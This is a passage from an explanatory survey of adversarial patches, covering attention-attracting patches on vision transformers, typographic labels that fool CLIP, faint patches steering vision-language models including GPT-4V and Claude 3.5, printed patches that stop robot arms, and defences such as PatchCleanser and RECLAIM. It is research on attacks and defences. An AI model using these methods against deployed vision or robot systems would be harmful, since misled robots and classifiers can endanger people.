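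Xiang and colleagues separately measured how much capping lowers accuracy by applying caps to undefended networks and testing them on unaltered ImageNette pictures. The capped versions also set negative scores to zero, which by itself lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

| Network | Width of receptive field | No cap | Cap of 15 | Cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 483 pixels | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
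| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 97.2% | 95.8% | 94.1% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 95.9% | 92.3% | 87.9% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 92.5% | 85.4% | 73.8% |

ResNet-50 classifies these pictures almost as accurately without large local scores, so a patch that produces such scores exploits a range of values that the model hardly needs. This holds for ten easy classes, but removing large scores might well reduce accuracy more with a thousand.

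For BagNet-9, large scores are much more useful. Few 9-by-9-pixel squares contain anything recognisable, so the few cells that do must outweigh all the others. The same applies to a small object in a large scene. Suppose two cells contain a bee and contribute 60 each to "bee", while twenty cells of petals contribute 5 each to "daisy". The classifier picks "bee" by 120 to 100. If each cell's contribution is capped at 10, it picks "daisy" by 100 to 20.

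Capping each cell's contribution leaves ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, but it protects that network less than a BagNet because a patch can reach most of the grid and add a capped contribution through each cell. In a BagNet, the patch reaches few cells, so a cap can support a robustness guarantee, though it lowers ordinary accuracy more.

### How a patch attracts attention

A vision transformer cuts the picture into tiles, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. A picture 224 pixels wide gives 196 tiles. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each token draw information from all the others, so a patch in one corner can affect every token from the first layer on.

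Karjauv measured how far information spreads in such networks. In about 90% of ImageNet pictures, two transformer-based classifiers assigned the object's class to at least one cell outside the object's bounding box. When Karjauv blanked out the object, the share fell to between 36% and 38%, so much of the evidence in the background had come from the object. For ResNet-50, the share fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%.

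Attention works by computing three lists from each token: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares one tile's query with another tile's key by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The higher this score, the more of the second tile's value the first tile receives. For all tiles together,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large when keys are long. Softmax turns each tile's scores into weights that add up to 1.

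If all 196 tiles score equally, each gets a weight of about 0.5%. If one tile scores 5 higher than the rest, its weight rises to 43%, and if it scores 10 higher, to 99%. With averaging, the banana in the 49-cell example kept its 200 points whatever the sticker added. But attention weights have a fixed total, so the other tiles lose whatever weight a patch gains. They don't lose all their information, because each token also carries its own earlier content forward to the next layer.

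*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains how one tile can score highly with nearly all the others. In trained transformers, the queries often lie close together and the keys form a separate cluster. If an attacker moves one key towards the queries, it becomes the best match for most of them. In a simplified model with random tokens, the researchers measured how much they had to change one token before at least 95% of queries gave it 99% of their attention weight. Less change was needed when the learned weights were larger, the keys were longer, or the inputs' average was further from zero.

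Trained networks tend to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the matrix that compares queries with keys can scale its input by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training.

Ordinary attacks tend to miss this weakness. When softmax has given a tile almost all or almost none of the weight, a small change in the tile's score barely alters the weight, so the gradient through the weight is too small to guide the attack much. Lovisotto and colleagues found that this gradient was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. Their attack therefore works on the scores before softmax. It tries to cause a wrong label, as other attacks do, and also to raise the average score between all the queries and the patch's key. A variant raises only the score for the class token, an extra token that collects information for the final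 label.

The researchers tested untargeted white-box attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, placing a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the top left corner, where it filled exactly one tile. The patch covered 0.5% of the picture, or 0.17% for the two models marked 384, which take larger pictures. DeiT models have the same basic design as ViT models but are trained differently. The table shows the accuracy that remained under attack, and its last column gives the results for the class-token variant.

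| Model | No patch | Ordinary attack | With attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T (smallest) | 73.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T (smallest) | 69.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |

Accuracy fell to 0% only on the two smallest models, and the ordinary attack had already reduced one of them to 0%. The attention term made the most difference on ViT-B-384 and hardly any on DeiT-B-384, so attracting attention can't be the whole explanation for every transformer. ResNet-50 kept more of its accuracy than most of the transformers, but a patch in the corner may do it unusually little harm. Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch in the centre could do more damage to a convolutional network.

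Their results for DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer, are better evidence for the mechanism. They placed a patch near the top left corner of each of 100 photographs, covering less than 0.64% of the picture, and ignored any detection that lay mostly under the patch. On one version of DETR, an ordinary attack reduced mean average precision from 54.4% to 31.8%, and adding the attention term reduced it to 2.1%. Patches designed only to attract attention in the first transformer layer, without regard to the detector's output, also reduced it to 2.1%. On another version, the attention-only patches reduced it from 53.0% to 29.5%, while the ordinary attack reduced it to 34.9%.

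Attention probably helps cause the error, since a patch designed only to attract attention would be unlikely to produce the error otherwise. This result also shows one way a detector can miss objects far from the patch. But every tile that attends to the patch also takes in the patch's own values, so these experiments don't show how much of the damage comes from those values and how much from losing the rest of the picture.

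### Traces in particular neurons and features

Transformers concentrate attention on a few tokens even when nobody attacks them. These tokens tend to appear in uninformative parts of the background and contain unusually large numbers. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces them to particular neurons and describes how to remove them by editing those neurons' activity. Another remedy is to give the network spare tokens, called registers, but according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), this only moves the excess attention to them. An attacker who draws attention to one tile may therefore be exploiting a tendency the network already has, though these studies did not test that with adversarial patches.

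Large internal values seem to play a part in attacks that alter the whole picture, but not always by getting larger. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that in two families of large vision transformers, such attacks sharply reduced some activations that are normally huge. This is almost the opposite of a patch that dominates an average with large scores.

The effects also seem to spread as they pass through a network. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) ranks neurons by their importance for ordinary and altered pictures. In the first three layers, few of the top neurons were important only for altered pictures, but in the middle layers the share reached 30% to 40%. A defence that edits a few neurons may therefore have to edit them in the early layers.

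In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In models that control robots, they found a feature that tracked whether a patch was in view. Suppressing it whenever a detector reported a patch raised one model's success rate under frequent attack from 26.0% to 32.4%. This small gain suggests that the feature accounts for only part of the patch's effect. Suppressing it all the time, with no patch present, cut success from 54.4% to 35.2%, so the feature evidently helps the model in ordinary scenes.

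### Covering the patch instead

Later certified defences avoid the drawbacks of narrow receptive fields by covering parts of the picture before the network processes it. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses 36 square masks, arranged so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. The network labels 36 copies of the picture, each with a different mask applied. On a clean picture of a dog, it usually labels every copy "dog". On an attacked picture, it should still label the copy with the patch fully covered "dog", but it may give other copies the attacker's label.

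The defence can't just accept the label of a copy that disagrees with the majority, because an attacker can influence every copy in which part of the patch remains. PatchCleanser therefore tries a second mask in each position on every such copy. The label should stay the same wherever the second mask goes if the first one removed the patch, but should change when the second mask covers a patch that the first one missed. PatchCleanser certifies a picture if the network labels it correctly under all 666 combinations of one or two masks.

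With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2% of the image. It labelled 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without a defence, so protection against small patches can lower accuracy on clean pictures by less than one percentage point. The main drawback is speed, since PatchCleanser takes about 0.67 seconds per picture and PatchGuard takes 0.04.

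Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, report 75.5% certified accuracy and 84.5% clean accuracy with a single round of masks. Their masks cover every possible patch position six times, so six masked copies of the image should give the right label. The program looks for a label that occurs exactly six times and, if there is none, returns the majority label. If an attacker makes a seventh copy give the right label too, that label no longer occurs exactly six times, and the program may return the attacker's label. The rule seems open to the problem that PatchCleanser's second round was meant to solve, so PatchCleanser's lower figure is safer to rely on.

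PatchCleanser also cannot certify a picture in which a patch has already succeeded, because it requires that masking never change the label, and covering the patch does change it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that no earlier masking defence can certify such a picture. Their method combines up to four masks to detect whether a patch is present before deciding what to certify. It certified 35.1% on ImageNet for patches 16 pixels wide, while *PatchCURE* (2023), a defence that balances accuracy against speed, failed completely on this test.

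All these masking defences need enough evidence outside any one small region of the picture, which traffic signs often lack. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran PatchCleanser on German signs with two normally trained networks, and it certified only 1.7% of the signs with one and 4.8% with the other. For the smaller network, a mask near the edge caused an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four central masks caused 50% to 59%. With this network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits.

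A person could not read those signs either. Preventing any small region from deciding the label would remove a patch's influence, but also the evidence that a driver properly relies on.

Saxena and colleagues improved the results by training the networks on signs with pairs of masks applied. For ResNet-50, the certified share rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, while accuracy on clean signs with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. When they attacked the signs with real patches, accuracy was 76.6% with no defence, 74.6% with the original PatchCleanser and 85.7% after the new training. Training cannot recover digits that a mask hides completely, so the gains must come from signs where part of the symbol, or another identifying feature, stays visible.

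## Written labels and printed patches against vision-language models and robots

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI taped a piece of paper marked "iPod" to an apple, and the company's image-recognition model CLIP labelled it an iPod. According to Gizmodo, CLIP gave this label a higher confidence score than it had given the correct one. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) called the trick a typographic attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*.

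Unlike the toaster sticker, the label has no optimised pattern, so an attacker needs a pen but no access to the model. People can also read the word and know what an iPod is, but they still call the fruit an apple.

### How CLIP matches pictures to words

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on pictures and text from the internet, so that a picture's numbers would match those of its own text better than those of other texts. To classify a picture, a user writes the possible answers, such as "apple" and "iPod", and CLIP picks the one that matches best.

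Goh and colleagues give a simplified formula for the match,

logit = xᵀWt / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

where x is the picture's list of numbers, t is the text's list and W is a matrix of weights. ‖x‖ is the length of x, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Dividing by the length means that evidence for one answer can lower the score of another. Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for fruit and one for gadgets, and W leaves them unchanged. The text "apple" is (1, 0) and "iPod" is (0, 1). A bare apple gives (4, 0), which scores 1 for "apple" and 0 for "iPod". If the paper label adds 6 to the gadget number, the picture becomes (4, 6), with a length of about 7.2, so "apple" scores 0.55 and "iPod" 0.83. The apple score falls by almost half although the fruit number is still 4, whereas the toaster sticker could win while leaving the banana logit at 9.

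### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

A written word can raise CLIP's score for a gadget because some units in its image network, called neurons, respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. Goh and colleagues found one that responds to spiders, to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, and to an image of the word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". By comparison, they found that a person-detecting neuron in an older classifier, Inception v1, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

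OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* describes a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". The researchers used the string to activate this neuron, which made the model classify a dog as a piggy bank.

A few such neurons can strongly influence the label. Goh and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier on top of CLIP that used only three neurons per class on average. The right class was still among its top five predictions 56.4% of the time.

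They also pasted words onto ImageNet photographs, with eight copies of a word on each. With "iPod" written across a photograph of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. With "pizza" written across a chihuahua, it gave "pizza" 83.7%. The model had given the correct breed only 17.5% without the words, so its answer was easy to change.

The SCAM benchmark measures the effect of misleading written labels on a large set of real-world images. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of written labels placed in front of household robots, reports that the 99 vision-language models tested on SCAM lost 26% in accuracy on average. The paper also describes SceneTAP, an attack in which a language model plans misleading text that fits the scene and looks natural to people. SceneTAP misled vision-language models in physical scenes too.

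### A cue that is often right

In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Fort argued that a written label should not count as a traditional adversarial attack. Fort pasted handwritten class names onto the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. When every name was correct, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

Words on objects are often good evidence of what the objects are, as with TAXI on a car door, and internet captions probably often repeat words that appear in the picture. CLIP's response to the label is therefore less arbitrary than a classifier's response to a patch of coloured noise. But CLIP can wrongly classify the image by the word even when the apple is in plain view.

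People rely on labels too. Someone who sees a closed jar marked "salt" will assume that it contains salt. If they can see that it contains coffee beans, they will conclude that somebody used the wrong jar. Written words can also interfere with people's judgements. Psychologists have known since the 1930s that people name the colour of ink more slowly when the ink spells the name of a different colour, though they usually still get it right.

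These errors may come partly from the descriptions CLIP is given to choose from. Users can add one such as "an apple with a paper label on it", and early users reported that better wording made the errors much less common. But the right answer was already on the list, as it was for the banana with the toaster sticker.

Fort also tested whether faint changes to the pixels could override a written label. In one example, a sticker had made CLIP classify a bird as a "deer", and a faint perturbation then made it classify the picture as an "automobile" with 98% probability. The probability was still 96% when Fort changed only pixels outside the sticker. Changes confined to the sticker often failed to alter the classification. CLIP's reading may therefore be harder to disrupt than its recognition of the rest of the picture, although the sticker also had fewer pixels to change.

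### Finding the parts that read

In transformer versions of CLIP, each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces the effect of written words to particular heads in the second half of the network, which pass the text on to the class token. Switching these heads off, without retraining, improved performance by up to 22.06% on a set of ImageNet photographs with misleading text and lowered accuracy on the ordinary photographs by less than 1%. Because *Dyslexify* changes the heads and measures the result, it is better evidence of a cause than the gradient maps in the dispute over the toaster patch.

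*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) extends this work and also isolates the components that respond mainly to text. Many larger vision-language models use CLIP to process pictures, and the same treatment made several of them substantially better at answering questions about pictures with misleading text.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026) keeps the text-reading heads but shifts their attention away from the image tiles. Across five versions of CLIP and four benchmarks, this improved results by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on general images by up to 1%.

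The small losses suggest that CLIP hardly needs these heads to name ordinary objects. But suppressing them weakens reading in every picture, even when the word is the best evidence available, so the model might identify the apple correctly but not the taxi. *Dyslexify* recommends its "dyslexic" models for uses where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text. People don't face this tradeoff, because they can read a label and then decide what it is evidence of.

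### Patches against models that answer in words

Larger vision-language models reply in free text, so they could in principle mention both an object and an odd pattern beside it. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked such models using only their written answers. They divided each picture into 49 squares and altered at most four, or about 8% of the picture, choosing those that affected the answer most.

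Most of the tests allowed changes of at most 16 levels on the 0–255 scale, so the altered squares were much fainter than a printed sticker. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about visible patches.

As a control, Ai and colleagues blacked out the chosen squares without adding a pattern, to see whether hiding that part of the picture was enough. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how similar its meaning was to the attacker's chosen answer, and separately to the model's original answer.

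| Model | Similarity to chosen answer, squares blacked out | Similarity to chosen answer, with pattern | Similarity to original answer, squares blacked out | Similarity to original answer, with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.463 | 0.841 | 0.928 | 0.557 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.478 | 0.845 | 0.909 | 0.538 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.463 | 0.865 | 0.916 | 0.544 |

Answers to unaltered pictures typically scored between 0.4 and 0.5 against the chosen answer, so a score of 0.46 does not indicate success. Blacking out the squares barely changed the original answers, so the pattern must account for most of the effect.

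The chosen answer in the main tests was "Unknown", which is a failure to answer rather than a wrong object. When Ai and colleagues chose "Bomb" instead, the scores were similar, between 0.78 and 0.85. Scores were 0.80 to 0.88 when they altered the most sensitive squares and 0.67 to 0.74 when they altered squares in random order.

These scores measure similarity, not how often the attacks succeeded. The researchers set 0.8 as the threshold for a successful targeted attack, and the two commercial models they tested, GPT-4V and Claude 3.5, had average scores below it, at 0.759 and 0.772. They made all the changes in image files, without printing anything or using a camera. Both commercial models are far behind the strongest public models of late 2026, and their scores can't be used to predict how those newer models would respond to a patch.

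### A printed patch in front of a robot

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs the robot's next movement. Because it doesn't output a label, researchers measure an attack by whether the robot completes its task. Each wrong movement also changes the next image, so errors can build up.

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm running OpenVLA, a publicly available model from 2024. They printed a patch 18 centimetres square and fixed it upright in the workspace, facing the overhead camera. They ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without.

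| Task | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |

With 50 trials per condition, the 95% margin of error on each drop is about 16 percentage points, so drops of 60 and 50 points are too large to be due to chance. But the experiment compared results with a patch only to results without one, so it doesn't show how the arm would have performed with a blank card of the same size.

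Wang and colleagues also made the attack more realistic by assuming that the attacker sees only the start of a task and cannot change the patch afterwards. In simulation, patches designed from the first 30 camera frames led to failure in 81% of runs on average, including runs that would have failed without the patch. The attacker still needed some information from inside the model, so the attack was not black-box.

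### Blank cards and ordinary pictures

Three other studies from 2026 included the missing comparison. All three ran it in simulation on LIBERO, a standard set of tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the optimised patch with a plain grey square of the same size in the same positions. It also shuffled the patch's pixels, which keeps every colour but destroys the arrangement. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary picture instead, and *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a random pattern. The table gives the share of tasks completed. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA, and π0-FAST is a separate model.

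| Study | Model and tasks | Control | No patch | Control in view | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | OpenVLA, all | Grey square | 68.8% | 67.9% | 0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | OpenVLA, all | Shuffled pixels | 68.8% | 69.6% | 0% |
| Han and colleagues | OpenVLA, all | Ordinary picture | 76.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
| Han and colleagues | π0-FAST, all | Ordinary picture | 85.5% | 79.2% | 0% |
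| Wu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, long tasks | Random pattern | 91% | 80% | 9% |
| Wu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, varied goals | Random pattern | 94% | 95% | 20% |
| Wu and colleagues | OpenVLA, long tasks | Random pattern | 54.2% | 24.2% | 0.8% |

The shuffled patch is the most informative control because it has exactly the same colours as the patch that stopped every run. The robot did as well with the shuffled patch in view as with no patch, so the arrangement of the pixels caused the whole effect in that experiment.

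However, random patterns and ordinary pictures can also lower success. In the last row, the random pattern alone accounted for 30 of the 53 points by which success fell. In Han and colleagues' test on OpenVLA, the ordinary picture accounted for 16 of the 76.5 points. Placement is one possible reason for the difference, since Zhu and colleagues put their squares only in background areas.

Wang and colleagues' physical test also used OpenVLA, so clutter may have contributed to its result. If a blank card had done as much relative harm as the random pattern in the last row, it would account for about 34 of the 60 points lost on the bottle task. The other 26 or so would still be a large effect for the patch's pattern, but nobody has measured the two effects separately on that robot arm.

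Han and colleagues placed a printed patch in the camera's view while a robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket, and the arm stopped. It resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back, which makes a coincidental fault unlikely. But they did not report how many trials they ran or whether they tried a blank card on the real arm.

Their simulations offer better evidence that the patch does more than distract. They designed it to produce a chosen movement, such as staying still, and counted how often the robot's actions matched. The actions matched 25% of the time without a patch, 82% when they had access to the model's internals, and 67% when they could see only its outputs. General confusion would be unlikely to produce the chosen movement so often.

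The patches in that study were also meant to look like ordinary pictures rather than coloured noise. They scored as more natural than older patches on numerical measures of image quality, but the researchers did not report asking people how natural they looked. If people take such a patch for an ordinary picture, it gives them no reason to stop moving the bread.

### Damage that remains, and attempts to prevent it

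Removing the patch does not necessarily let the robot complete its task, because the robot may already be in an awkward position. To measure this, Wu and colleagues started each condition from the same moment in the simulation, then removed any patch and let the robot continue with the same amount of time left. In two conditions, they used no patch and instead added errors to the robot's movements, matched in size to the errors the patch caused. The table shows how often the robot completed the task after two seconds of disturbance.

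| Disturbance | Long tasks | Varied goals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random pattern | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Added errors in changing directions | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Added errors in one constant direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Optimised patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |

Random errors of the same size did much less lasting damage, so the patch must have pushed the robot in directions that mattered for the task. Wu and colleagues did not identify what made those directions harmful. No object had left the workspace, and the failed runs ended because time ran out.

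They then retrained the model on situations that the patch caused and tested it with new patches that stayed in view. On long tasks, success rose from 7.7% to 47.4% when the retrained model took over after 0.4 seconds, but only to 20.5% when it took over after two seconds. Simpler retraining on pictures with patches pasted in worked about as well. Each test used fewer than 30 situations, so small differences between the methods mean little.

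Simple image processing barely helps. Wang and colleagues compressed and blurred the camera image, and the average failure rate stayed at about 80%.

Zhu and colleagues' defence, RECLAIM, looks for regions outside the robot itself that persistently draw the model's attention. It tries several ways of covering or blurring each one, and keeps a change if the region then draws less attention and the model's next movement remains usable. Against the patch that had made every run fail, RECLAIM raised the success rate to 52.9%. Covering every suspicious region without this check raised it to only 7.1%, probably because the objects the robot needs also attract attention.

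With no patch in view, RECLAIM made little difference overall, but on the longest tasks it reduced success from 50% to 30%. With the harmless grey square in view, success on those tasks fell from 53% to 28%.

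## Whether people can tell what the machine sees in a patch

Karmon and colleagues thought many of their corner patches looked like small versions of the target class, but they already knew which class each patch was meant to produce. Zhou and Firestone tested whether people without that knowledge could identify a patch's target class.

### Choosing between two labels

In their sixth experiment, Zhou and Firestone used 22 of Karmon and colleagues' photographs. Each had a patch in the bottom right corner, and Inception v3 had given the target class a probability above 75%. They recruited 200 people online and told them about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers.

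For each photograph, participants guessed which of two labels the machine had given. One was the target class, and the other was a foil that the researchers drew at random from the labels of the other photographs. Five ordinary pictures of each class appeared with the labels. For a photograph of a subway train with a patch in the corner, participants might have to choose between "milk can", the machine's answer, and "jaguar".

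Zhou and Firestone excluded people who quit early or typically answered in under a second, which left 195. Of these, 87% picked the machine's label more often than chance. Agreement was also above chance for all 22 photographs.

"Subway train" was not one of the options, so participants couldn't give their usual answer. The experiment therefore measured whether people could find a resemblance to the target, not whether they would count that resemblance as evidence of what the picture showed. Zhou and Firestone also didn't repeat the test with the patch covered, so some guesses may have come from the rest of the scene. For instance, a person might have thought a metal can fitted a train better than a jaguar did.

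### How strong the agreement was

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) challenged these results in a short paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, and followed it with a full reanalysis, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They objected that counting the people who score above chance hides how often each person agreed with the machine. Someone who matched it on 12 of 22 photographs counts as much as someone who matched it on all 22.

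If every participant had a 60% chance of matching the machine on each photograph, about 83% of them would count as above chance, including half of those who scored exactly 11. A figure of 87% is therefore compatible with quite modest agreement.

The problem is worse with more labels to choose from. In one of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images. Random guessing would produce one match on average, so two matches were enough to count as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that even blindfolded participants would score 45% on this measure. Zhou and Firestone reported 88% and 90% for two versions of the experiment, but none of the 335 participants matched the machine on half of the images.

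The table compares the two measures for all of Zhou and Firestone's experiments. The averages come from the reanalysis.

| Images | Choice | Average agreement | By chance | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 abstract patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 98% |
| Same patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 91% |
| Same patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 10.1% | 2.1% | 88% |
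| Same patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 90% |
| 8 images like television static | Which image fits a given label | 29.0% | 12.5% | 81% |
| 100 altered handwritten digits | Nine digits, leaving out the original | 16.0% | 11.1% | 89% |
| 22 photographs with a corner patch | Machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% | 87% |
| 106 rendered objects with altered surfaces | Machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% | 83% |

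People did well on the patch photographs by either measure. If they either knew the answer or guessed at random between two options, an average of 73.5% would mean that they knew it for about 47% of the photographs.

The reanalysis gives the patch result as 7.3 out of 10 images, but Zhou and Firestone used 22 and wrote that each person saw all of them. It also lists 9 images for the digits experiment, which had 100. People in that experiment chose from 9 digits, so the number of choices may have been mistaken for the number of images, but that can't explain the 10 in the patch result.

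The exact average, 73.49%, fits ten images better than 22. If 195 people each judged ten images, there would be 1,950 answers, and 1,433 matches would give 73.49%. With 22 images each, there would be 4,290 answers, and no whole number of matches gives that percentage. The average may therefore cover only ten photographs, though a missing answer or one extra participant could also explain the mismatch. Either way, the true average must be above 50%, because all 22 photographs showed above-chance agreement.

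Participants also seem to have differed a good deal in accuracy. If everyone had been equally good at the task, with an average of 73.5%, then 94% of them would have scored above chance on ten photographs, or 99% on 22. Only 87% did, so some people were probably close to guessing while others did much better than average.

### What the two measures can support

Firestone reviewed the reanalysis for the journal and defended the original measure in the reviews published with *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* If 95% of people on a diet lose weight, Firestone argued, nobody can call the diet completely ineffective, even if most of them lose only a little. Nguyen and colleagues, who made the abstract patterns, had called such images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and Zhou and Firestone had wanted to refute that claim. According to Firestone, Nguyen later agreed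 that the phrase might have been an overstatement.

The title of the critics' first paper, that humans "cannot" decipher these images, is too strong for the patch photographs. Firestone was right that the results refute that claim, and the average agreement refutes it too. But average agreement is the better measure for comparing people with a classifier, because it shows how often they give the same answer. On these photographs, people were right about three times in four when choosing between two labels, while the classifier had picked the target from 1,000 labels.

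A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), applied a stricter test to the original data. It counted a person as agreeing with the machine only if that person's own score was too high to be explained by chance. The share of people who passed fell from 83% to 16.3% for the rendered objects and from 81% to 8.4% for the television static.

These drops are less severe than they look. With only eight static images, a person needed about five matches to pass, while guessing would give one. Firestone made a related point about a similar test in a draft of the critics' paper. If everyone guessed, half would score above chance under the looser count but very few would pass the strict test, so the two percentages should be compared with different baselines.

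The post also found that participants in the digits experiment had answered "8" to almost everything, so agreement in that experiment is weak evidence of what they saw. Its author thought only the patch experiment's results were solid.

### Small pictures and easy foils

The post's author objected to the patch experiment for a different reason. Some patches contain what looks like a small picture of the target, so people can pick the right label without any insight into how a network works. In the photograph with the highest agreement, the target was "rock beauty", a yellow and black reef fish, and the patch seemed to show one. Another patch seemed to show a milk can.

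Random foils make the task even easier. Someone who sees only a vague yellow shape can choose a yellow fish over a milk can. Dujmović and colleagues tested the effect of this with harder foils for ten of the abstract patterns. For a pattern with a bright orange curve, which the network had labelled "volcano", participants had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can include a glowing curve.

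With these foils, people picked the machine's label 28.5% of the time, when chance was 25%. A separate group given random foils picked it 49.8% of the time. The network had given each pattern its label with more than 99% probability, out of 1,000 classes. Dujmović and colleagues concluded that people used features such as colour and curvature to rule out bad answers, and that these features rarely pointed to one class.

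This experiment didn't test patches, so the 28.5% doesn't apply to them. Its finding about random foils probably does, because the patch experiment used them too. Harder foils would presumably lower the 73.5%, but accuracy should drop less for a patch containing a small, recognizable fish than for an orange curve. Testing this would require offering "rock beauty" alongside the names of other brightly coloured fish.

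Firestone objected that the critics had picked their foils by eye to suit each pattern, so it was unsurprising that other people also found them suitable. Zhou and Firestone had used a less subjective foil, the label the machine ranked second, and agreement on the abstract patterns fell only to 61.6%. That test may be too easy, though, because the machine's second-ranked label isn't necessarily the alternative people find most plausible.

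The choice of images also matters. Dujmović and colleagues took ten classes with five abstract patterns each, and asked 100 people which pattern looked most and least like its class. New participants agreed with the network well above chance on the patterns chosen as most like their class and below chance on those chosen as least like it, although the network was equally confident about both sets. A different set of 22 patches might therefore have given a noticeably different result.

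### The knowable-noise conjecture

Zhou and Firestone proposed a general rule, which they called the "knowable noise" conjecture. It says that an attack will tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target class if three conditions hold:

- the noise is visible to a physical sensor such as the eye
- the image is robust and also fools other systems
- the attacked system recognises a wide range of images about as accurately as people do

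The reasoning is that a pattern that fools many networks can't depend on the peculiarities of one. Accurate networks have presumably all learned some of each class's visual features, so a pattern that works on all of them should contain some of those features. Zhou and Firestone thought the toaster sticker looks "quite like a toaster" and expected other attacks to be similarly decipherable.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, had noticed the same tendency. They altered a photograph of a cat so that networks would label it a dog. The more networks they used to design the change, from one to ten, the more the picture looked like a dog to the researchers. They showed this with only one picture, which they chose because the cat already looked somewhat like a dog.

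The best test of the conjecture so far used abstract patterns. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 that at least nine out of ten networks had labelled the same way. People picked the networks' label much more often than chance when the other options were random, but slightly less often than chance when the other options were based on what other people had said the patterns looked like. Two randomly chosen networks agreed with each other on more than 90% of these images, while a network and a person agreed on only about 10%.

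Fooling more networks therefore did little to make the patterns more recognizable to people. The conjecture can still be defended. A pattern may resemble a volcano but resemble a lighter even more, so people would choose "lighter" even if the conjecture were true. The critics also removed any pattern that one of them considered a real picture of its class, so participants never saw the most recognizable examples. Some of the ten networks, such as SqueezeNet, are much less accurate than people, so the third condition was only partly met.

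The conjecture is hard to refute because its terms are so loose. "Tend to" allows exceptions, and almost any coloured shape resembles a given class more than some random alternative. A more informative version would predict that people choose the target over the foils they find most tempting, but the evidence on abstract patterns goes against it.

### An owl that becomes a turtle

Patches designed to look like something else pose a more direct challenge. In *One Thing to Fool them All*, Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman (2022) printed a picture of an owl and placed it next to a pair of jeans. ResNet-50 labelled the jeans alone correctly with 98% probability and the patch alone "great grey owl" with 81%. It labelled a photograph of the two together "loggerhead", a kind of sea turtle, with 93%.

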